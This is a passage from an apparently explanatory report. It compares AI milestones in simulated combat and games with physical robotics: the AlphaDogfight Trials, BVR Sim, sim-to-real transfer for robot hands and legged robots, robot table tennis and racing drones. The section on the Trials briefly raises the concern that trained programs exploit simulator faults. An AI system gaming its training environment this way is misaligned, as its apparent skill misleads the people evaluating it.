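Exact knowledge of the target's position matters a great deal for a tactic that depends on aim. At 500 feet, a sideways error of nine feet (less than three metres) in the estimated position is enough to put an otherwise perfect aim outside the scoring cone. A real fighter would have to work out that position from radar, cameras or other sensors while both aircraft turned hard. The Trials therefore can't show how much of Heron's advantage came from better flying and how much from better information. Later tests on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA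 used for real dogfights, did not fully separate the two either. According to The War Zone, a data link sent the human-flown aircraft's state to the programs on the X-62A.

Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and had to see, or read from a display, the information that the program received as numbers. APL designed his display to match the program's information as closely as possible, with an icon that pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view and a red flash when he was being hit. The simulation also spared him the force of a real 9 g turn, which would have pressed him into his seat with nine times his weight.

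Heron's program attacked head-on and sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent. The Center for Public Integrity reported that pilots in training normally may not attack directly head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents, but it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris. The Trials' simulator had no debris, and the program would have lost only a round in a collision.

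The simulated gun was also easier to aim than a real one. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, compared it to a laser beam because it instantly hit whatever was in front of it. A real shell takes most of a second to cover 3,000 feet, and a crossing target moves hundreds of feet in that time, so the pilot has to aim at where the target will be. The simulated fights had no missiles, wingmen or other enemies.

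Even in the simulator, tiny numerical differences could change the result of a fight. Lockheed Martin's team found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. Over many steps, at 50 a second, these differences could put the simulated F-16 in a completely different position, and they sometimes turned a win into a loss. To remedy this, the team cut the network's inputs to six decimal places and its commands to two. Real sensors err by far more than a millionth. Such errors may turn losses into wins as often as the reverse, so they need not lower a program's average, but they are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single fight.

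### Theatre or a fair first test?

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, was among the more cautious commentators. According to The Next Web, he said that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" and that the programs might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. A common concern is that programs trained in a simulator will learn to exploit its faults. Some behaviour in the engagements was peculiar, but nobody seems to have established whether a fault in the flight model caused it.

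Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, told FedScoop that the test was "totally AI theater". DARPA had partly invited such criticism when its acting deputy director, David Honey, opened the final by declaring the tools ready for weapons system designers to use.

The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* defends the simplicity of the test. It argues that an experiment should have few variables, so that its results have few possible causes, and that this one was only meant to find out what a program could do at that stage. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) similarly describes the aim as showing that a program could quickly learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated dogfight. A Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone advised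 fellow pilots to ask what advantages a program would have over them rather than dwell on the contest's rules.

This reply is a good defence of the experiment, but it does not justify conclusions about real combat, which the experiment did not test. Breaking Defense quoted a fair summary of the result from Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator at the final: "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works".

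Pilots and engineers also disagree about whether Heron's head-on attacks were a flaw. Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports the argument that a tactic can frighten human pilots and still be effective. A high risk of collision might be acceptable for an uncrewed aircraft cheap enough to lose, in which case it would not need to follow the human rule. But debris damages uncrewed aircraft too, and whether the risk is worth taking depends on the aircraft's cost, which the contest's scoring did not include.

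The date of this milestone is open to argument. Pope and colleagues mention an earlier program, described in 2016, that had beaten an Air Force weapons-school graduate in a different simulator. This program, ALPHA, used decision rules produced by simulated evolution rather than a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Its developer told Digital Trends that the simulator modelled sensors and weapons realistically, so in this respect the earlier contest was harder. Counting from ALPHA instead of the Trials adds four years to the lag between simulated and real dogfights. The Trials did affect expectations, and within three weeks of the final the US defence secretary was predicting real dogfight tests by 2024.

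EpiSci, another of the eight teams, later tried a step between simulation and real flight. Its program flew a simulated Chinese J-20 fighter against a human pilot in a real aircraft, who saw the J-20 through augmented reality. The Batch reported that the program ran on the computing hardware available in the real aircraft and responded to live data from satellite positioning and motion sensors. The program therefore faced real computing limits and imperfect measurements of its opponent, but its own aircraft still followed its simulated flight model exactly.

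### Layered control and the BVR Sim experiment

A program that moves the control surfaces directly has to learn how one particular aircraft responds, and it may have to relearn this for another. Layered control avoids much of this learning by having a policy decide what the aircraft should do, such as turn right and climb, while a conventional fast controller, called the inner-loop controller, works out how to move the surfaces and throttle. APL's simpler practice opponents already worked this way. PHANG-MAN was hierarchical in a different sense. Its selector chose among tactics, and the chosen policy still controlled the stick.

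*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open simulator for beyond-visual-range combat that divides control between a policy and an inner-loop controller. Every 0.4 seconds, the policy picks one of 15 heading changes, one of 15 altitude changes and one of nine speed changes, and decides whether to fire. The inner-loop controller then corrects any difference between the aircraft's heading, altitude and speed and the values the policy set, using settings specific to the type of aircraft. JSBSim computes the aircraft's motion in steps of at most 0.02 seconds.

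To test whether tactics carry over between aircraft, they trained a policy only on the F-16 and then froze it. The policy flew five types of aircraft one-on-one against a fixed rule-based opponent, in 960 fights for each type. In one condition each aircraft had its own controller settings, and in the other they all used the F-16's settings. The table compares the share of fights won by the policy with that of a rule-based program, Rule A.

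| Aircraft | Own controller settings | F-16 settings | Rule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.81% | 53.13% | 31.88% |
| F-15 | 47.40% | 24.90% | 3.82% |
| F/A-18 | 22.00% | 1.88% | 11.41% |
| F-22 | 80.11% | 0.00% | 44.31% |
| F-4N | 32.47% | 26.04% | 8.75% |
| Mean of the four new aircraft | 45.50% | 13.21% | 17.07% |

The two conditions are the same for the F-16, so the small difference there roughly indicates the random variation. Most of the other differences are far larger. The frozen policy won more than twice as many fights on the new aircraft as Rule A when it had the right settings, but did worse than Rule A when it had the wrong ones. The F-22's 80% is partly due to the aircraft itself, since Rule A also had its best results in it.

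This is transfer of the system in the strict sense, because nobody retrained the policy. It works because a command to turn right by 20 degrees means the same thing in an F-15 as in an F-16, as long as something on board can carry it out. With the wrong settings, the command no longer has the same effect. The F-22 responds so differently from the F-16 that the policy never won when it flew the F-22 with the F-16's settings.

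Sun and Tan also trained a second policy on all five aircraft. With the right controller settings, it won 52.66% of its fights in the four types other than the F-16, about seven percentage points more than the policy trained only on the F-16. Getting the settings right had added 32 points. Training on more aircraft did not make up for a controller that couldn't carry out the policy's tactics. With the F-16's settings, the second policy won only 0.34% of its fights in the F-22 and 0.78% in the F/A-18.

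This is mildly encouraging for real aircraft. Engineers have long built inner-loop controllers, and they can tune one on the real machine without changing the tactical policy. If the controller follows commands about as well in the air as in the simulator, much of the error in the flight model won't affect the policy. But all five aircraft were models in one simulator, with the same simplified radar and missiles, and the controllers were tuned for those models. The experiment shows transfer between simulated aircraft, and a real aircraft would add errors that no model includes.

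Layering can also make control too coarse for a gunfight. BVR Sim's heading commands come in steps of about six degrees, far too large to hold an opponent in the two-degree cone that decided the AlphaDogfight Trials. This hardly matters when a missile guides itself to the target. For a gunfight, the designer would need to add a separate aiming controller or let the policy fly the aircraft directly, which would make the policy harder to transfer to another aircraft type.

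The evidence is also thinner than 960 fights per entry suggests. Many fights with one trained policy are little evidence of how a second training run would have turned out, and Sun and Tan could recover only the overall results of this older experiment, not the records of individual fights. They claim only that the controller matters, not that their learning method is better than others. Their simulator models electronic warfare, weather, terrain and countermeasures incompletely, and it selects the target and weapon automatically when the policy fires. The policy's task therefore omits much of what makes BVR combat hard for a pilot.

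## Experiments with walking robots, robot hands and table tennis

The AlphaDogfight Trials took place entirely in a simulator, so they could not show how much of a program's skill carries over to real hardware. Experiments with ground robots can show this, because researchers can stand a fallen robot up and try again. Laboratories have therefore run policies with and without a particular method of correcting for the simulator's errors, and counted how often each policy fails.

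In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of the field, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the mismatch between simulator and reality from the performance a policy loses because of it. They argue that nobody can remove the mismatch completely, or needs to, as long as the policy tolerates what remains. They trace the mismatch to many sources, including how objects look to a camera, friction and contact, sensor noise, wear, motors and gears, and delay.

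### Appearance

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. They trained it only on crude simulated pictures that varied enormously. Images from a fast simulator look little like photographs, and the researchers did not try to make theirs more realistic.

For each picture, their program placed the object and up to ten distractor objects at random on a simulated table. It gave every surface a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern, moved the lights, and shifted the camera by a few centimetres. Training reduced the squared distance between the network's estimate and the object's true position, which the simulator supplies automatically. Colours and textures carried no information about the object, so the network had to rely on size and shape. If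 the simulated pictures varied enough, a real photograph would be just another variation to the network.

The resulting network located real objects with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot using two such networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. When the team left distractors out of the training images, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Fixing the simulated camera in place raised the error for a single object from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres, and leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

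Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, recorded a larger drop with a network that estimated how a cube was oriented in a robot's fingers. Without randomised images in training, the network was off by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real pictures. A random guess would be off by about 126 degrees on average, so the network had learned nothing that applied to real pictures. With randomised images, the error rose to 6.5 degrees in simulation but fell to 7.8 degrees on real pictures.

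These networks learned from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, so this remedy owes nothing to AlphaGo or its relatives.

### Friction, contact and sensor noise

Domain randomisation can vary the simulator's physics as well as its images. Let *ξ* stand for one complete set of physical parameters (friction, masses, delays and so on), and *J*(*π*, *ξ*) for the total reward that policy *π* collects, on average, in a simulator with those parameters. Ordinary training maximises *J*(*π*, *ξ*₀), where *ξ*₀ is the engineers' best estimate. Domain randomisation instead draws a new *ξ* for each practice run and maximises the average:

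E[*J*(*π*, *ξ*)]

A strategy that works at only one level of friction now gets little reward. But an error shared by every version of the simulator can still distort the policy, so the choice of *ξ*₀ matters. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), in practice engineers first calibrate the simulator against the real machine, then randomise its parameters around the calibrated values so that the range has a good chance of including the real ones.

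Contact between objects is especially hard to simulate. Materials deform under pressure, and surfaces in contact can switch quickly between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators save computing time by treating bodies as rigid and using simple rules for friction, so a robot hand controlled by a policy trained in simulation may drop objects.

In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block in its fingers. To prepare it for physical conditions, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied friction by up to 30% and the masses of the block and the hand by up to 50% during training. They also added effects that their simulator lacked, including slack in the gears, delayed commands and small random pushes on the block. They left out the hand's touch sensors because they could not simulate them well.

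To measure what each ingredient contributed, they trained separate policies that each left one out, and ran each policy ten times on the real hand. The score was the number of target positions the hand reached in a row, up to 50, before it dropped the block or spent 80 seconds on one target.

| Training | Median score | Best of ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| All variations | 13 | 50 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 45 |
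| Fixed friction, masses and other physical parameters | 2 | 7 |
| No gear slack, delays or other added effects | 2 | 16 |
| No variations at all | 0 | 6 |
| All variations, block located by cameras | 11.5 | 46 |
| No sensor noise, block located by cameras | 3.5 | 20 |

In the first five rows, a motion-capture system located the block very accurately, so adding noise in training mattered less. Ordinary cameras gave noisier position estimates, and leaving noise out of training reduced the policy's median score by more than two-thirds. Ten trials is a small sample, and even the best policy's scores ranged from 1 to 50. But the team interleaved the trials of the five motion-capture policies on the same hand, and the drops to 0 and 2 are too large to attribute to chance.

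OpenAI Five's unmodified training system, used with a plain simulator, produced a policy that reached no targets in six of ten trials. On this evidence, the method that won at Dota 2 contributed little without techniques from robotics.

But randomisation also made the task much harder to learn. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomisation, and reaching the same level with full randomisation took about 100. OpenAI's system ran on 6,144 processor cores, so it could simulate 100 years in 50 hours. The ability to train on that scale was most of what carried over from the game, and it was useful here because randomisation required so much more experience.

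The hand's policy also needed memory. Its median score was 13 with a recurrent network, which keeps information from earlier steps, and 3.5 without one. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the team could tell from the network's internal state, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The policy was in effect measuring the block, so it could adjust its behaviour to the one it was holding rather than merely tolerate errors.

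The same policy still did worse in reality than in simulation, with a median score of 13 against 50. With an eight-sided prism, the real-world score fell to 5, and with a sphere the team never got more than a few rotations in a row.

### Wear, and the Rubik's cube

A real robot also changes with use and repair. By 2019 OpenAI had made the hand more durable by adding rubber to its fingertips, strengthening its tendons and altering a pulley in its wrist. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 policy on the modified hand, the policy's median score fell from 13 to 2.

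Automatic domain randomisation starts with a single simulator and no variation. The algorithm widens a parameter's range when the policy performs well at the edge of that range, and narrows it when the policy performs badly there. Engineers therefore do not have to guess how much variation the policy can handle.

The team compared automatic randomisation with the ranges it had chosen by hand in 2018, training one policy with each method for just under 14 days with the same settings. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 out of 50 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The policy trained with automatic randomisation averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. Choosing by simulated score would therefore have selected the policy that did worse on the real hand. With far more training, automatic randomisation reached an average of 32 on the real hand.

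OpenAI then used the method for the Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out with the fingers of one hand. In each trial the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as difficult for the fingers as solving it. The best policy completed a full competition scramble in two of ten trials and half a scramble in six. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When cameras measured the angles instead, the policy completed half a scramble twice but never a full one.

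With only ten trials, the true success rate for a full scramble could be anywhere between about 3% and 56%. A competition scramble has about 20 moves, so if each move were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, a hand that completed 20% of scrambles would succeed at about 92% of individual moves. Physical tasks often consist of many steps, so a robot that is quite good at each step can still fail most of its attempts at the whole task.

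Later work relaxed some of the laboratory conditions. OpenAI's hand sat inside a cage of cameras and tracking equipment, while the hand in *DeXtreme* (2022) worked in an open laboratory. It also had to turn its block to arbitrary orientations, including ones with no face pointing upwards.

### Motors, gears and delay

System identification corrects the simulator instead of training the policy to tolerate the simulator's errors. It was decisive for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. A motor drives each of ANYmal's 12 joints through a spring, so the turning force at a joint depends on the motor, gears, spring and control software, and on the delays between them. An earlier model of these actuators needed nearly a hundred parameters.

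Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, kept the standard equations of motion for the legs and body but replaced the motor equations with a small neural network. The network predicts the turning force at each joint from the joint's velocity and the gap between its commanded and actual positions, at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The earlier values matter because a joint's response is delayed and depends on what the joint was doing a moment before.

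To train the network, the team had ANYmal move its feet up and down for less than four minutes while people pushed it. With 12 joints and 400 measurements a second, this gave more than a million samples. On movements produced by the finished walking policies, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumed instant, perfect motors.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train the walking policies in the combined simulator, which ran about a thousand times faster than real time on one desktop computer. No training session took more than 11 hours. The team varied the masses and centres of gravity of the simulated robots because it expected its estimates of them to be off by up to 20%.

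To test the learned motor model's contribution, the team trained one policy with perfect motors and another with a conventional motor model that they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling. The legs shook violently, probably because the simulators did not represent the delays properly. The X8's nose oscillated for a similar reason. Its engineers fixed the problem by exaggerating the delay, while the walking robot's team measured how the joints actually behaved.

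With the learned model, ANYmal walked at 1.5 metres a second, 25% faster than its previous record and slightly slower than the 1.58 it reached in simulation. It also followed changing speed commands more accurately than the best existing controller and used less power. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions the team tested, including one almost upside down. The policies kept working through more than three months of heavy use, with up to two kilograms of extra equipment and a replacement drive whose spring was three times stiffer. OpenAI's experience with its rebuilt hand suggests this was not guaranteed.

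This result used only four minutes of real data and was one of the most encouraging for the game method. But people still had to decide what to reward. The team estimated that an expert needs about two days to design and tune the rewards for walking. The recovery policy took about a week, partly because it is hard to design a reward that teaches the robot not to damage itself.

Walking robots have improved rapidly since then. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a newer ANYmal chose among several learned skills to cross randomly arranged obstacles and climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high. Simulators can now run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. Aljalbout and colleagues count walking over difficult terrain among the main successes of simulated training, and note that two-legged robots are a more recent addition. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025),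 Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking policies for humanoids in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

Training robots to make harder movements still requires real data. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to imitate athletic human movements such as jumps. They recorded how the real robot's motion differed from the simulation, trained a network to compensate for the difference, and continued training the policies with that correction. Engineers also correct simulators with data from real flights.

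The method's use of enormous amounts of simulated practice has transferred well to walking. As with the X8, the training did not use tree search or self-play. Feedback can usually correct a stumble.

### Table tennis against people

Table tennis has an opponent, a clear score and very little time to act, so it resembles a dogfight more closely than walking does. Researchers have used it to test robots since 1983, mostly in simplified versions with ball launchers or no serves.

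*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot, an industrial arm mounted on rails that moved it along and towards the table. The robot played at the level of a solid amateur, winning 13 of 29 full matches against people it had not played before. According to a workshop version of the paper (D'Ambrosio et al., 2025), it won all its matches against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players and none against the most advanced players.

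The team trained the table tennis robot's policies in simulation, had the robot play real people, and used what it encountered in those games to decide which balls to include in the next round of training. One level of policies chose among skills, and another carried them out. According to the project's website, this choice differs from choosing a move in chess or Go, where players can reliably carry out any move they choose. In table tennis, a strategically second-best shot may be the right one if the robot can play it more reliably.

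Less than two years later, *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) reported much stronger results for Ace, a robot built by Sony AI. In April 2025 Ace played five elite players, each with over ten years of intensive training, and two professionals from the Japanese league. Licensed umpires applied the official rules, with a minor change to how a game ends. Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals, winning one of the seven games.

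Ace has since improved. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* (2026) reported that it won one of two matches against professionals in December 2025. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), it then won matches against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, 26th in the world. The evidence for these later wins is the company's own account, which, unlike the results of the 2025 matches, has not been peer reviewed. Even so, table tennis is now arguably a physical milestone of the kind forecasters once expected to take much longer than Go.

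Ace learned to rally entirely in simulation, practising one shot at a time. Every 32 milliseconds, a learned policy uses the state of the robot and recent measurements of the ball to choose where the joints should be 32 milliseconds later. Conventional software turns this into a smooth movement and checks that the robot can still stop without hitting itself or the table. The learned policy therefore has to solve only part of the problem, as in the layered control of aircraft.

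During training, the simulator gave the critic the exact state of the ball, while the policy received only noisy measurements like those from the real cameras. The critic could use the exact state because it isn't needed during an actual match. OpenAI used the same arrangement for its robot hand.

The simulator still used real data to set realistic starting positions and speeds for the ball. Serves needed more human input. The robot copied its toss from human demonstrations, and a search algorithm found ways to hit the ball in simulation. Expert players then faced these serves from the real robot, and the team kept those that were hard enough to return.

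Ace differs from AlphaZero most importantly in what it learned to achieve. AlphaZero could play both sides in an exact simulation, so it learned from *z*, the final result of each game. To train Ace to win, Sony would have needed a simulated opponent that moved, misread spin and chose shots as people do, which Dürr and colleagues name as a key obstacle. They instead trained Ace to return each ball with some desired property, such as heavy topspin, and had a separate program choose among these skills during the match. Ace's training therefore did not use self-play, the part of the game method that one might expect to be most useful in a contest.

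Human players' winning shots were faster and had more spin than their average returns. Ace's winning shots were no faster than its other returns, which suggests that it won by getting the ball back until the opponent missed. It returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians a second (about 70 turns a second). It also reacted quickly when the ball clipped the net, a rare event that is hard to simulate. Nature Asia (2026) reported that the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura had never thought one of Ace's shots was possible, but Ace convinced him that people could play it too.

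All seven players in the 2025 tests were facing Ace for the first time. This was fair in that Sony had not prepared for them individually either, but the tests don't show whether players could learn to exploit patterns in the robot's play over many matches. Opponents found ways to exploit KataGo, so a test with players who are paid to practise against a fixed version of Ace would be more informative than another win against a newcomer.

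Ace's sensors also gave it an advantage that few other robots have. Nine cameras around the court located the ball 200 times a second, to within 3 millimetres on average, and three more devices followed the ball with mirrors and telephoto lenses to measure its spin. Together they gave Ace most of the perfect state information that the AlphaDogfight simulator gave its programs. Sony could set up this system because a match takes place in a small room. Nobody can surround an air battle with cameras, and a household robot has to rely on the sensors it carries.

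*HITTER* (Su et al., 2025) reported a humanoid robot that exchanged up to 106 table tennis shots in a row with a person, though keeping a rally going is much easier than winning points. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) addresses competitive play and separates strategy from the execution of strokes.

In October 2021, Sony AI's program GT Sophy beat leading players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It used a variant of soft actor-critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm that later trained Ace, and Peter Wurman and Peter Stone worked on both projects. This is good evidence that the method transferred, and even that people who succeed with games may be well placed to succeed with robots. But it is weak evidence that game milestones predict when physical ones will follow, because nobody seems to have named table tennis in advance as the physical counterpart of a racing game.

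### Fusion reactors and kitchens

DeepMind, a laboratory known for games, has also applied reinforcement learning to a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, then ran it on the real reactor without further training. The policy adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. The method again did not include self-play or tree search. The task also came with a way to score the results and a good simulator, though the team discouraged the policy from entering conditions where they did not trust the simulator.

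Household work has neither an easily built simulator nor an easily defined reward. A simulator for walking needs one robot and some terrain, while a simulator for tidying kitchens would need thousands of objects, many of them soft, wet or breakable, each with its own friction. Researchers would also have to define a reward for tidiness. Simulated training has produced results in manipulation, including assembling parts and rearranging objects on a table, but these tasks are narrower than household work.

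Leading systems for general manipulation have therefore relied largely on human demonstrations. A person operates the robot by remote control, or performs the task with a hand-held gripper, while cameras record. A network then learns to predict the person's next movement from the images. DeepMind also used imitation for the first stage of AlphaStar, but AlphaStar could then improve by playing millions of games, and a kitchen robot has no equivalent. If a small mistake puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, its next prediction may be worse, and errors can grow.

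The robotics company Physical Intelligence described such a system in *π0.5* (2025). The company trained it on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes, as well as data from other robots and web images and text. The robots could clean up kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data, though they still made mistakes. For comparison, OpenAI's hand needed 100 years of simulated practice to turn one block, about 2,000 times those 400 hours.

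Robots have achieved respectable success rates on short tasks in unfamiliar places. In *On Bringing Robots Home*, Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023) tested a robot on 109 tasks in 10 homes, with about five minutes of new demonstrations for each task, and it succeeded 81% of the time. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) used no new demonstrations. Their policies opened doors and drawers, picked up napkins and bags, and set fallen objects upright in new surroundings, with an average success rate of 90%, including retries after a failure.

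A 90% success rate would be excellent for a Go program but is poor for a robot that must complete many steps in a row. If clearing up a kitchen takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes all ten about 35% of the time. Retrying helps when the robot notices its mistake and can undo it, as when it drops a napkin rather than a glass.

A milestone in Go or StarCraft is little help in predicting when robots will be ready for this kind of work. Progress depends more on how much real-world experience people can collect and how well a network generalises from it to a new room. Advances in language and image models are probably a better guide than advances in games, because systems such as π0.5 build on models of that kind.

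Reinforcement learning has begun to return to robot manipulation, but at a later stage of training. Physical Intelligence reported in *π\*0.6* (2025) that it first trained a system on demonstrations, then let it practise on real robots while people corrected some of its mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this practice more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Trial and error therefore helps with household tasks too, but each trial still takes several minutes on a real robot, and sometimes a person has to put things right afterwards.

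## Small aircraft: racing drones, interceptors and balloons

Sony's table tennis robot followed the ball with cameras placed around the court, but a racing drone has to carry its own sensors and computer, and one mistake can wreck it. Drone racing also has clear rules and human champions, so beating them is about as close as flight comes to a game milestone.

Racing drones are quadcopters, which steer by changing the speeds of their four propellers. A human competitor flies the drone by remote control through a course of gates, wearing a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera. Autonomous drones first competed with each other in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and they were very slow. The table shows top speeds from *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026).

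| Year | Race or drone | Top speed (metres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Academic race, Daejeon | 0.6 |
| 2017 | Academic race, Vancouver | 0.7 |
| 2018 | Academic race, Madrid | 2.0 |
| 2019 | Academic race, Macau | 2.5 |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot series, winning team | 9.2 |
| 2022 | Swift | about 22 |
| 2025 | MonoRace | 28.2 |

The tracks differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. The largest relative increase in speed came in 2019, when Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League offered a $1 million prize and gave every team the same hardware. The prize and the hardware probably contributed more to that increase than any advance in game-playing AI. Even then, the two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional human pilot to complete the course.

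### Swift and its corrected simulator

Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, was the first to beat human champions. It raced three of them in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. A world-class pilot designed the track, which had seven square gates and a 75-metre lap, according to *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). Each race lasted three laps, and the human pilots had a week to practise on the track.

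Swift's software has two parts. The first estimates the drone's position and motion from a camera and a motion sensor. A neural network finds the corners of gates in the images, and the software compares them with a map of the track to correct the position estimate. The second part is the policy, a small network that takes in the estimated position and motion and the location of the next gate. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands that human pilots give, and an inner-loop controller converts them into motor commands.

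The reward at each step was

*R* = progress towards the next gate + bonus for keeping the gate in view + bonus for smooth commands − penalty for a crash

where progress is the reduction in distance to the gate since the previous step. Swift's team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, which limits how much each update can change a policy. The first round of training used 100 simulated drones and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

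A policy from this first round was not good enough for racing, because the simulator's air flow and sensor errors were too unlike the real ones. The team therefore had it fly the real drone around the track, using exact positions from a motion-capture system in the hangar. Three runs, or about 50 seconds of flight, provided enough data to fit two residual models, which are learned corrections to the simulator. The first corrects the motion:

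acceleration in the new simulator = acceleration from the physics model + residual

The simulator finds the residual by combining the errors from the five recorded moments most similar to the present one. The second model adds errors to the position, speed and orientation that the policy receives. It draws these errors at random from a distribution fitted to the flights, because the team found that perception errors varied from run to run, while errors in the motion were largely repeatable. The team then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

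The corrections need to be accurate only where the drone flies, but further training could in principle move the policy into states that the 50 seconds did not cover. To check this, the team flew the new policy, fitted new corrections and trained again. The lap time changed by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of corrections seems to have been enough.

In simulated tests with realistic air flow or sensor errors, Swift finished the course, while three alternatives completed no laps. One alternative had trained with domain randomisation. Another followed a precomputed fastest path and had set the best lap time under ideal conditions. The comparison favoured Swift because only Swift had learned from real flights. When the team gave the alternatives the same model of sensor errors, they did better but did not complete the track reliably.

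### How Swift lost ten races

Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. If the two sides were evenly matched, Swift would still win at least 15 races about one time in five, so the score alone is weak evidence that it was the better racer. Its speed advantage is much clearer, since its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time.

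Swift lost ten races: four because it collided with its opponent, four because it collided with a gate, and only two because it was slower. It did not track its opponent and always flew as fast as it could, even with a comfortable lead, whereas the human pilots could slow down and take fewer risks when they were ahead.

Swift also had advantages unrelated to how well it chose its path. It responded to sensor data in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier. Its motion sensor measured accelerations that a pilot on the ground can't feel. But its camera took 30 pictures a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120.

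University of Zurich's *On the cover page of Nature* (2023) compares Swift's result with Deep Blue's and AlphaGo's victories. But Swift depended on a particular track, while a Go program can play on any standard board. Its corrections came from flights on that track with motion-capture equipment, which most places lack, and a change of lighting could make its perception fail. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge these limits. *On Your Own* (2025) has since reported professional-level racing under several lighting conditions and in places where the team never had exact position measurements.

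### MonoRace: one camera and a small network

MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, competed in a race whose organizers, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League, supplied identical drones and chose the hall and the track. They prohibited outside positioning systems and precise measurement of the course. Each drone had a single camera with a rolling shutter, which records an image line by line and so distorts it during fast movement.

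MonoRace estimates its position in five steps:

1. The camera takes 90 pictures a second. The software predicts where the next gates should appear and keeps only that part of each picture.
2. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. The team trained it on 3,500 artificial images and 500 real ones.
3. A conventional program fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area. It takes the points where the lines cross as the gate's corners and discards those that don't fit the expected pattern.
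4. A geometric calculation uses at least four corners, together with the known sizes and locations of the gates, to work out where the camera must be.
5. A Kalman filter, which gives more weight to more certain measurements, combines this position with readings from the motion sensor.

On the fastest lap run, only 963 of 1,620 pictures contained enough corners for the fourth step, so the filter often had to rely on the motion sensor. The filter also has to correct for image delay, because at top speed the drone covers almost half a metre in the 17 milliseconds that the team assumed in its simulations. It applies each picture to the moment when the camera took it, then updates the position with the motion readings since then. In simulation this reduced the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres. Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi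 Autonomous Drone competition* reports that the drone of another team at Abu Dhabi crashed in a test flight after the team had noticed excessive variations in sensor delay.

The policy has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, and is small enough to run on the drone's flight-control chip. It takes in 24 values that describe the drone's motion and the next two gates, and outputs four motor commands 500 times a second. Unlike Swift, it has no inner-loop controller, because such controllers become unpredictable when the motors are near their limits. This is the opposite of the layered approach in the BVR Sim experiment. Omitting the controller allows faster flight on one type of drone, but the policy itself has to learn how that drone's motors respond.

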